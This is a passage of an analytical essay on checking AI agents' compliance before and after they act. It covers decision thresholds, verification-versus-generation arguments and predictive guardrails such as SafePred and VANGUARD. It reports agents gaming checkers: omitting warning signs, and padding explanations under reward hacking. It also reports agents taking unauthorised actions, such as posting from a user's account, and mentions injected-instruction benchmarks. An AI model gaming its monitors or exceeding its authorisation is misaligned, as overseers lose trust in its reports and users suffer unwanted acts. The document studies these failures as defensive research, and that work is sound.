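The best rule blocks about seven harmless promises for each violation it catches. Elkan (2001) similarly notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card purchase that is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $100 purchase only when it exceeds about 15%.

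The checker can reduce its 80 misses only by blocking many more harmless promises. Ray defines a frontier that gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate, for any decision based on what the judge observes. To cut the misses to 40, the checker would have to block half of the unmarked promises at random, since it can't tell them apart. It would then block 5,340 harmless promises, more than half of the total.

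The threshold works only if the probabilities are right for the acts being checked. Suppose the retailer improves and leaves only 100 refunds unpaid, while the sign stays as common as before among both paid and unpaid refunds. The sign then marks about 949 promises, of which 60, or 6.3%, go unpaid. This is below the threshold, so the checker should now approve everything. Elkan proves a general formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes.

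*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) adds that the threshold is optimal only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that of the acts it gives a 12% chance of leading to a violation, about 12% do. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) instead describes testing candidate thresholds on a set of past cases and choosing the one with the lowest total loss from errors.

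### What a later report adds

Suppose a reviewer looks at the same 10,000 promises a month after the deadlines. She has only the original messages and the customers' complaints, not the bank records that would settle nearly every case. Customers complain about 80% of the unpaid refunds and, by mistake, about 1% of the paid ones. Both rates are the same with or without the warning sign.

| Warning sign | Complaint | Promises | Unpaid | Share unpaid |
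|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 105 | 96 | 92% |
| Yes | No | 895 | 24 | 2.7% |
| No | Yes | 153 | 64 | 42% |
| No | No | 8,847 | 16 | 0.2% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the later checker should find a violation only when there is both a sign and a complaint. She then makes about 113 errors, compared with the action-time checker's 200. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should find a violation whenever there is a complaint. She then makes 40 misses and 98 false alarms, and the weighted total, counting each miss as ten false alarms, falls from 1,680 to 498.

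An ideal judge who keeps X and also sees a report R cannot do worse than before, because she can always ignore R and give the verdict she would have given without it. In symbols,

E[min(η(X, R), 1 − η(X, R))] ≤ E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

A complaint helps a checker only if it changes some verdicts. If wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing one, a complaint about an unmarked promise doesn't change the verdict, because it raises the probability of a violation to only 42%, below the 50% needed to find one.

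Real reviews fail to meet the conditions of this argument in several ways. If the retailer has deleted the messages, the reviewer no longer has X, and the best rule based on complaints alone makes 138 errors. She will make the same 138 errors even with the messages if she treats every complaint as proof. She may also answer a different question, such as whether the customer was upset. If the checker blocked the marked promises, nobody will learn which of them the retailer would have kept.

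A checker may gain little accuracy from seeing the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares monitors that look for errors in a model's written reasoning. Those that read the whole text, including its conclusion, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, and missed 38.3% of errors. Those that judged each step before seeing any conclusion scored 0.614 and missed 42.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the conclusion, because the step-by-step monitors also had to make many separate decisions. One of them flagged about 82% of the texts that contained no error.

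A better verdict can also come too late to be useful. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes three points in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first observable sign of trouble. In one run the agent was beyond recovery at step 7, before any outside sign of trouble had appeared. The retailer, by contrast, can still pay a late refund when a complaint arrives.

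### Missing information and an unsettled future

Uncertainty is usually divided into epistemic, which more data would remove, and aleatoric, which more data would not. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this division leaves out uncertainty that can be removed only by data from a different source. His construction amounts to a hidden coin toss and two clerks who take questions about it. The first clerk answers every question by tossing a fresh coin, and the second reports how the hidden coin landed. Someone who questions only the first clerk learns nothing about the hidden coin, however many questions they ask, though one question to the second clerk would tell them how it landed.

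In the refund example, a checker that has seen only fifty marked promises may have a poor estimate of the 12%, and more records of the same sort will improve it. Whether a refund is paid may also depend on whether the manager is on leave. If the messages never include that information, reading more of them won't help, but the staff rota would. Suppose the rota shows that the manager is away for 150 of the marked promises, and that 100 of those refunds go unpaid, compared with 20 of the other 850. Blocking only the 150 reduces the errors from 200 to 150, or the weighted total from 1,680 to 1,050 when a miss counts ten times as much as a wrongful block.

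The remaining 20 might be cases in which the manager was at work, intended to sign, and fell ill the following week. On the day of the promise, neither the messages nor the rota indicated that the manager would fall ill.

Papers disagree about how much uncertainty can be removed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one treats as noise. The strictest definition in *Position* (2025) counts uncertainty as irreducible only if no possible model could remove it, because X lacks the features needed to predict the outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for replacing the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty with measures based on the decision at hand and its losses. That seems the most practical approach for a checker. It values the rota at 630 units a year, which the retailer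 can compare with the cost of collecting it.

### Would a more capable checker escape the bound?

One might object that these numbers are for a crude checker, and that a capable model would make far fewer mistakes because it would read the whole message and notice dozens of details the warning sign leaves out.

The objection is right that the 2% minimum applies only to a checker that sees nothing but the sign. The sign is a summary of the text and can't contain more information than the text does, so the minimum error rate for a checker that reads the full text is no higher and may be much lower. That rate depends on how much the message reveals about the following weeks. A better model can get closer to it but can't go below it without access to more information.

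Even a checker with an exact copy of the agent would sometimes be wrong, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the copy pays the promised refund in 90 of 100 simulated weeks, the checker's best verdict is to approve the promise, and that verdict will be wrong about one time in ten. The checker could still be wrong about an agent with no randomness, because the agent would be responding to emails that nobody has written yet.

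If the world is deterministic, a checker that knew everything could work out what those emails will contain. η would then always be 0 or 1, and the formula would give a minimum error of zero. This is of little use to a retailer, because its checker will never have an X of that size.

Adding checkers doesn't help if they all see the same information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result in finance: no number of monitors makes an irreversible event less likely if they learn of it only as it happens. A mandatory settlement delay or a confirmation step can help, because it changes which actions are possible. Agreement among checkers is also weak reassurance. Engineers often measure uncertainty by how much separately trained models disagree, but Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the uncertainty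 remains.

A capable checker can, however, change the outcome. If it reminded the manager every morning until she signed, fewer refunds would go unpaid. This would lower η even if the checker's judgement on the day of the promise were no better than before.

### Generators selected for passing the check

So far the agent has made the same promises whatever the checker did. That changes if the developer trains the agent on the checker's verdicts, or tries several agents and keeps the one that passes most often.

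Selection works as intended if the agent learns to replace its marked promises with ordinary unmarked ones. About 89 of 10,000 refunds would then go unpaid instead of 200. But the agent can also learn to leave out the mention of the manager's signature, which removes the warning sign without changing the risk. The table shows the best possible results as this omission becomes more common, with a miss still weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

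| Marked messages that now omit the sign | Promises blocked | Violations missed | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 1,680 |
| Half | 500 | 140 | 1,840 |
| All | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

The retailer is breaking as many promises as before, but the checker now approves more of them, so someone who watched only the number of blocked promises would think the agent was improving. The lowest possible cost has risen because X contains less information about V.

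*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the quantities needed to work out how many approved acts comply. If a share p of all acts comply, and the checker approves compliant acts at a rate τ and violating ones at a rate f, the compliant share of approved acts is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

When half of the marked messages omit the sign, f rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the share of violations among approved promises rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. *Odds Law* (2026) argues that a checker facing this kind of pressure has to withstand a generator that searches for what the checker will wrongly accept. The refund checker can't, because although it approves only 40% of violations at first, it would approve every violation by an agent that never mentioned the signature.

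Selection can mislead even if the generator learns nothing. Suppose a checker of mathematical answers wrongly approves 5% of incorrect ones. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. On a problem that it solves one time in twenty, about 49% are wrong, because it produces so few correct answers to approve. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?*, where human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed. On problems that needed two attempts to produce a passing answer, 28% of the passing answers were wrong. The figure was 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found at most half as many errors, putting the last figure at 24.4% and 12.6%.

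In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of training directly. They had a four-billion-parameter model explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, in a setting where they could compute exactly which features mattered. The checker used in training tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't detect irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

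The true score also got worse in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the drop varied. The experiments used small models and a single training method. They also tested explanations rather than delayed harms, but a checker that can't detect padding is in much the same position as one that can't observe later harms. Training on users' immediate ratings carries a similar risk, since the ratings can rise while the real benefit falls.

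Not every blind spot grows this way. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a checker that tested only whether the decision was correct, the model reached the maximum score almost at once and learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accept some wrong outputs. In two of three model families, the share of wrong outputs among those accepted stayed flat, even when training lasted twice as long. The models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training, and the tests just rewarded them. For the hidden share to grow, the generator probably has to find a way of passing that is easier or better rewarded than complying.

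### What a five-minute test can't count

Estimating η requires watching acts long enough for violations to happen, but tests of AI agents are often short. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 6,864 runs of agents on 286 tasks, using four models. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. In one run, the user asked the agent to consult a forum about a programming error, and it posted a reply from the user's account.

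Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such short runs may miss failures that take days or several sessions to develop, or that arise only after a task passes through many hands. The limit matters little for the forum post, which was a breach as soon as the agent sent it, but a refund promised for next week can't become overdue in five minutes. The benchmark also checks for particular forbidden actions, whereas failing to pay is an omission. Some agents were still working when their runs ended. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, reached the turn limit in 22% of its runs.

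A test of this kind could lead the retailer to choose the wrong rule. If only 30% of violations showed up before the test ended, the violation rate among marked promises would appear to be 3.6% instead of 12%. Since that is below the 9.1% threshold, the checker would approve every promise and miss 200 violations instead of 80.

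## Whether checking is still easier than complying

Many proposals for supervising AI systems start from the idea that it takes less effort to judge a piece of work than to produce it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that it is much easier to work out which smartphone you prefer than to build one. If the same is true of AI systems' work, people can oversee systems that do things they couldn't do themselves. The idea also matters for training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to be much smarter at tasks whose results can be verified.

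The idea is appealing largely because of examples from mathematics. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can check within seconds by multiplying them. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if the two primes have 1,000 digits each, finding them is practically impossible, but checking them still takes a split second.

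A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some questions have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, give a precise version of a similar belief about software, that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking proposed ones.

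Outside mathematics, the difficulty of checking varies. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) says it takes little effort to verify whether code passes a specific test, but a lot of effort to verify whether it meets its specification or whether an academic paper is good.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to norms, the argument has three premises:

1. Finished work is easier to judge than to produce.
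2. Whether someone has complied with a norm is a property of their finished work.
3. The checker sees whatever decides compliance.

The argument that checking is easier than complying fails in the kettle shop's case, even if its other two premises are true, because the checker doesn't see what decides compliance. The finished work is the promise of 3 March together with the payment due by 10 March. Anyone who has both can judge compliance easily, but on 3 March the checker has only the message.

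The bank's record of a $40 transfer would be an excellent certificate that the shop kept its promise, and a very simple program could check it, but on 3 March that record doesn't exist. For a hidden breach, though, a certificate of compliance could have existed at the time, such as a photograph of the damp-proof membrane taken before the builder poured the concrete. For a cumulative breach, the certificate is the complete set of landings or answers.

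Judging part of a course of action can also be harder than judging all of it. A commenter on Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* suggests that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world may belong to a harder class of problem than NP. Similarly, it is easy to see that a finished chess game ended in checkmate, but telling whether an opening move leads to a forced win would require considering every possible reply.

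### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, wrote that post to show that checking can be harder than complying even when nothing is hidden or delayed. Suppose the norm is "write a program that halts", meaning one that eventually stops. Complying is trivial, since a program can print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, explains that Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to other properties of programs in 1953. Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than generating among problems whose solutions are easy to check, which he calls "a less impressive claim".

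Several commenters replied that a checker doesn't have to accept every program it receives. One would send back any program whose halting wasn't obvious and ask for another. A second would require a proof that each program halts, and reject any proof that was too hard to follow. A third noted that programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves are easy to recognise and always halt.

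Another commenter's example shows how much a certificate can help. Anyone can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but confirming that it has two is very hard given only the product, because the checker then faces Cook's factoring problem. If the generator must also supply the two primes, the check becomes easy.

A commenter on another post, Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), explains why generating is sometimes easier than checking. A generator can stay within a class of cases it understands well, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. A checker with enough authority can remove this advantage by accepting only cases from that class. A commenter on the halting post points out that many websites do this. They don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify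 that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation such as markdown instead.

Sending back doubtful programs is less reliable against an adversary. A generator trying to get something past the checker will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't, and the checker won't send those back because it won't doubt them. The commenter who proposed sending programs back answers that someone could then point out the trick. Security flaws in code are hard to find, but a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm, and if the report is disputed, the person who found the flaw can prove it by breaking into the system.

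These replies work well for programs but less well for promises. If the checker sends back "We will refund you $40 by 10 March" and asks for something easier to verify, rewording the message won't help, because the payment will still be in the future. Asking again helps only if the agent can do something different, such as paying at once or putting the money in escrow. Nobody can settle the matter on 3 March by pointing to a missed payment, because the payment is not yet due.

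Another reply in the halting discussion is that checking never has to be harder than generating, because the checker can run the generator's procedure and see whether it finds a solution. This doesn't work for a promise, because running the procedure again on 3 March would only produce another promise.

### The generator does not know the future either

So far this shows only that a checker can't always judge compliance when the act takes place. But the original claim was that checking is easier than complying, and a commenter on Wentworth's post about Christiano objects that Wentworth overlooks this comparison. Wentworth argues that most of the goods in his house have flaws he couldn't easily have noticed when he bought them. The commenter replies that this matters only if making better goods from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Similarly, the shop's agent can't foresee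 next week's events any better than the checker can. If neither knows whether the customer will be paid, it's unclear why complying should be easier than checking.

Keeping a promise doesn't require a prediction, because the agent only has to respond to events as they happen. If the bank rejects the transfer on 8 March, the agent can correct the account number and try again on the 9th. A checker that has to give its verdict on 3 March would need to predict both the rejection and the second attempt. The agent therefore has the advantage when it makes the promise, even if it knows no more than the checker, because it can influence the outcome. By 11 March, checking is easier than complying. The checker needs about a minute to look for a $40 transfer and a message releasing the shop, while the agent had to remember the promise for a week, find the money and send it.

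An agent may have less control than this suggests. If the refund goes out only when a manager signs a form, the program that wrote the message has hardly more control over the refund than the checker does. The shop as a whole still has more, because it employs the manager and can tell her to sign.

A hidden defect gives the generator a different kind of advantage. A builder who leaves out the membrane knows it's missing, but the owner sees only smooth concrete. An inspector who visits before the concrete goes in, however, can spot the gap with less work than laying the membrane would take. The generator also doesn't always have more information than the checker. An AI agent that copies a salary file into a public folder may have no information about who can open the folder, while a checker that scans the folder's permissions would have it.

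After the outcome, the checker usually knows where to look for a hidden defect, but finding it may still take a lot of work. In an example from the discussion of Wentworth's post, 100 workers each contribute one part to a product that works only if every part is right. When the product fails, a worker still can't tell whether he made his part properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. Making each part correctly might have taken only an afternoon, so checking could indefinitely remain harder than complying here.

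The objection is much stronger for a slow harm that nobody can foresee. Another commenter lists hydrogenated vegetable oil among the products whose faults people discovered only by making and selling them, sometimes after decades. Suppose a careful manufacturer sells this oil under the norm "do not damage your customers' health". When it sells the first bottle, neither the manufacturer nor an inspector can tell whether the oil is harmful. The manufacturer doesn't know which recipes are harmless, so it can be sure of complying only by selling nothing. Decades later, researchers with health records can find the harm, but by then the manufacturer can read the same studies. A norm of reasonable care would avoid the problem, because a well-informed checker could apply it at the time of sale.

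It is easy to put too many harms in this group. Wentworth describes sitting at a desk whose screen is at an awkward height. He adjusts his neck without noticing, and later it hurts and he has to work out why. A shopper who tries the desk for two minutes won't discover the problem, but a manufacturer that had people work at it for a full day probably would. The manufacturer then has the advantage at the time of sale, because it can run a test that the shopper can't.

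### The cost of approving only what can be verified

A checker could avoid this problem by approving only acts whose compliance it can establish immediately. For programs, that might mean accepting only those without loops. Such programs always halt, but almost no useful software could be written without loops. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about proving software safe, makes a similar complaint. The speaker doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and calls the approach "uncompetitive" there.

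We can work out the cost for the retailer whose agent promises 10,000 refunds a year, of which 200 go unpaid. If the retailer could pay 7,000 of these refunds at once instead of promising them, it would prevent the 50 violations among them. The other 3,000 refunds have to wait for something, such as a returned parcel or a manager's signature. They include the 1,000 promises with the warning sign, of which 120 go unpaid, and 2,000 without it, of which 30 go unpaid. As before, a missed violation costs ten times as much as blocking a harmless promise.

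| What happens to the 3,000 that must wait | Violations missed | Harmless promises blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 150 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Block the 1,000 marked promises | 30 | 880 | 1,180 |
| Block all | 0 | 2,850 | 2,850 |

Paying at once where possible is a clear improvement, since approving all 10,000 promises cost 2,000, but requiring proof for the rest is not. Compared with blocking only the marked promises, requiring proof prevents 30 more violations but also blocks another 1,970 promises that the retailer would have kept. That is worthwhile only if a missed refund is more than about 66 times as bad as a wrongly blocked promise. A late $40 refund clearly isn't that bad, but violating a norm against poisoning people might be.

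Wentworth has the second kind of stakes in mind. When a commenter accused him of implying that most important properties are hard to verify, he replied that one such property is enough to make it unsafe for people to hand over the work of aligning an AI system, if their survival depends on it. A checker facing such stakes could reasonably refuse much useful work.

The table also assumes, often wrongly, that blocking is safe. A doctor can't show today that a new drug will cause no harm in ten years, or that leaving the patient untreated will cause none. If she is allowed to do only what she can prove harmless over ten years, she may have no permissible option. The retailer has a milder form of the same problem. When its checker blocks a promise, a staff member takes over and, unless the same rule applies to her, may make the customer a promise that is no easier to verify.

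### When checking is easier

Checking is still easier than complying, but only when the facts that decide compliance are already fixed and the checker can find them with less effort than complying takes.

Some of these facts become settled with time, since by the end of 10 March the shop has either paid or not. Escrow can largely settle them earlier by taking the payment out of the shop's control.

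The condition about information can fail even after a long wait. To check that a kettle model has injured nobody in ten years, someone would need reports from every household that bought one, and would have to distinguish injuries caused by faulty wiring from those caused by spilled tea. Testing the wiring before sale would be far less work.

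## Forecasting consequences before the act

A checker that can't wait ten years for injury reports, or even a week for a refund, can try to predict what an act will lead to. Roboticists did this before language models existed. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes filters that look a fixed distance ahead and override actions that could put a machine in a state that could lead to a violation.

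A robot's filter can often use equations of motion to predict what an action will do. No such equations exist for an agent that edits files and answers email, so developers use a second model to predict the consequences of its actions. A predictive guardrail is a program that makes these predictions and can stop the agent from acting. Simulated outcomes can also help people rate actions during training, but a guardrail uses them while the agent is working.

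### From a proposed act to a verdict

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, give the example of an agent that deletes logs, which can make a later audit impossible. Suppose a company's server is short of disk space and its agent proposes to delete last year's logs. A predictive guardrail would handle the proposal like this:

1. The guardrail holds the command before it runs.
2. A predictor, usually a language model, describes the near consequence. The deletion frees 40 gigabytes and the server keeps working.
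3. The predictor describes the later consequence. When auditors ask next spring who changed the payment records, nobody will be able to tell them.
4. The predictor compares both consequences with the company's policies, one of which requires it to keep audit logs for seven years, and gives the command a risk score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the command and explains why. The agent may then propose moving the logs to cheaper storage, and the guardrail checks that proposal afresh.

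A checker that considered only the immediate consequences would probably allow the deletion. But the deletion breaches the seven-year policy, and nobody may notice until spring. The forecast helps by connecting a routine command to a policy the checker might otherwise have overlooked.

SafePred's predictor is a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. Before the agent starts work, SafePred turns written safety documents into a list of rules and adds a rule that each act should serve the user's goal. The predictor receives these rules with every proposed act, along with the state of the screen, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes one statement about what will change on the screen and another about how the act will affect the rest of the task. It doesn't simulate the future one step at a time, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. In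 their published cases, SafePred blocks any act that scores above 0.7, and the agent revises the act and its plan.

Forecasts can't lower a checker's error rate below the minimum derived earlier, but real checkers often miss consequences they had enough information to foresee, and forecasts can reduce those mistakes.

### Training a model to forecast

SafePred's main version relies on a large model's existing knowledge. For *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to forecast consequences. They used language models to invent tasks and tools, play the agent and make up the tools' replies, so no real tools ran. They then cut the record of each run at important moments. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before the cut safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and summarised what came after. This produced 75,180 examples.

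Their guardrail model, VANGUARD, began as the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. It learned to write a summary of what the agent would probably do next, and then to judge the record with the help of that summary. In training, it wrote eight summaries for each example and gave eight verdicts on each summary. The reward for a summary was

r = ½ × S + ½ × u

where S measures how closely the summary matches what happened next in the record, and u is the average reward of the eight verdicts, which depends almost entirely on whether they were correct. A summary with S = 0.6 and u = 0.8 earns 0.7.

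Rewarding only similarity could favor a summary that gets most details right but omits the one email that leaks a password, while rewarding only useful verdicts could favor a false summary that happens to prompt the right label. In tests, using either reward alone led to more successful attacks and much less completed work than combining them.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of written forecasts. The network keeps a numerical summary of the run and updates it with each proposed act. From this it estimates whether the act is hazardous in itself and whether the run is heading towards a hazard. Each step towards a hazard can look routine, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. DreamGuard needs about 0.025 seconds per check, whereas SafePred took more than seven seconds in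 the same tests.

### Results from SafePred and JANUS

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on GPT-4o, an older model, working as an agent. They used two benchmarks. OS-Harm sets tasks on a simulated desktop computer, and they used the 100 tasks that involve either hostile planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes. WASP contains text planted on GitHub or Reddit that is meant to hijack the agent. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, a prompt listing the rules, and HarmonyGuard, which checks acts against the rules without forecasting their consequences. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies and the percentage it completed.

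| Guardrail | OS-Harm, complied | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, complied | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| List of rules | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on all four measures, though it nearly doubled token use on OS-Harm compared with no guardrail. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

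There is much less evidence about delayed risks. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term. The agent already complied in 41 of them with no guardrail, and in all 44 with either SafePred or the general safety prompt, although with the prompt it completed only one task. SafePred's published completion rate for these tasks is 35.0%, which is the same as its rate for all 100 tasks and doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 44. Subtracting the completions among the other 56 tasks from the total gives 11 completed with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

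Many of the long-term tasks also concern hidden breaches, such as storing a password in plain text or writing code that just returns the answers a test expects. A careful inspector could find these the same day by reading the code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't represent delayed or cumulative harms.

Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent, and measured how often an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe. This rate averaged 39.7% without a guardrail, 23.0% across six other defences and 7.1% with VANGUARD. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, whose planning tasks include risks from delayed consequences. The rate on that benchmark fell from 84.2% to 7.5% with VANGUARD, compared with 32.3% for the best baseline.

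The paper's headline gain of 15.9 percentage points is over the average of the six defences. The best of them was Qwen3-8B without the extra training, at 16.0%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about nine points. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on harmless tasks only on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and not on LPS-Bench. The agent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with VANGUARD, the same as with no guardrail, and 58.8% with Qwen3-8B.

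VANGUARD was much less effective when it could see only the first quarter of a run's record. The average rate on three of the benchmarks was then 28.0%, compared with 7.2% when it could see everything up to each step and 43.2% without a guardrail. Much of its protection therefore depended on later evidence.

### Advice and enforcement

These tests compare complete systems, so they don't show which part of a guardrail is responsible for the results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much influence the forecast had. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own judgement. With advisory prediction, it could consult a predictor but was free to ignore the answer. With enforced prediction, a gate checked the agent's acts, sent back any it blocked for revision and checked each revision. The benchmark's own access restrictions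 applied throughout, and the same model served as agent and predictor in the main tests.

The table shows results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows. Safety adherence starts at 100 and loses points for crossing limits on tools, resources and information. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: enforced |
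|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforcement improved safety adherence for all four agents. It barely reduced the amount of work Qwen3.5-27B completed and did not reduce Gemini's, but GLM's fell by more than eight points. Averaged across the models, enforcement used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without prediction.

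Results on simulated household tasks were worse. The share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini under enforcement, but it fell for the other three agents. Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6 Terra's share was 27.5% with no predictor available and 22.0% in the advisory version, even though it never consulted the predictor. Either results vary that much between runs, or just telling the agent about the predictor changed its behaviour.

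The harm from advice looks more consistent for Qwen3.5-27B. Zhao and colleagues tested it with three predictors on the digital workflows, and its safety score fell by between 3.4 and 5.9 points with each one. This may be because agents treat a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and queried the predictor about filing it. The predictor forecast no violation, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

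Good advice can also fail because the agent can't carry it out. In one household task, an agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow that strip to be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

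Agents may also fail to benefit from accurate forecasts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents test moves in an exact copy of their environment, in tasks such as pushing boxes and crossing a frozen lake. Outside the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with this option than without it. The tests measured task success rather than safety, but they suggest that agents offered a forecast won't necessarily use it well.

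### Why accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts separately from agents' decisions. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and asked whether the proposed act, or a specific later act, would be risky. The later act came at most five acts after the proposed one in digital workflows and at most two in household tasks.

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of risky acts that the predictor catches. In an invented set of 1,000 acts, of which 50 are risky, the two could behave like this:

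| Prediction | Risky acts caught | Risky acts missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the proposed act | 40 | 10 | 20 | 97.0% | 80% |
| For the fifth act after it | 10 | 40 | 5 | 95.5% | 20% |
| No warnings at all | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |

The predictor misses four times as many risks at the longer horizon, but its accuracy drops by only 1.5 points because most acts are harmless and it still classifies nearly all of those correctly. In several of the models, recall also fell sharply after the proposed act while accuracy stayed fairly steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how an agent's environment will change, kept comparatively stable recall when it predicted the later risk directly.

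Predicting each intermediate step didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B, with the full policies and the longest horizon, it was more accurate than direct prediction but caught fewer risky acts. Some misses may also be unavoidable, because the test compares each forecast with a single recorded continuation, and the same agent might have acted differently in another run.

### Inverted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of forecasts mattered by altering it under enforcement. In the most drastic version, they reversed the risk judgement, so that the gate allowed acts the predictor rated risky and blocked those it rated safe. Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence was 90.1, higher than with genuine forecasts, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

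If the predictor considers 90 of 100 proposed acts safe, an inverted gate blocks those 90. The agent can barely work and probably seldom gets far enough to commit a serious violation. A high safety score can therefore come from stopping the agent. This doesn't seem to explain the gain from genuine forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, because its completion score fell by only about one point. It might explain part of GLM's gain.

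Another version replaced the predictor's explanation with unrelated text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on faithful use of the forecast. That conclusion seems too strong, because the gate still received the original risk judgement and could block the same acts. The agent lost only the explanation of what to change, which would make the task harder to finish. For Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

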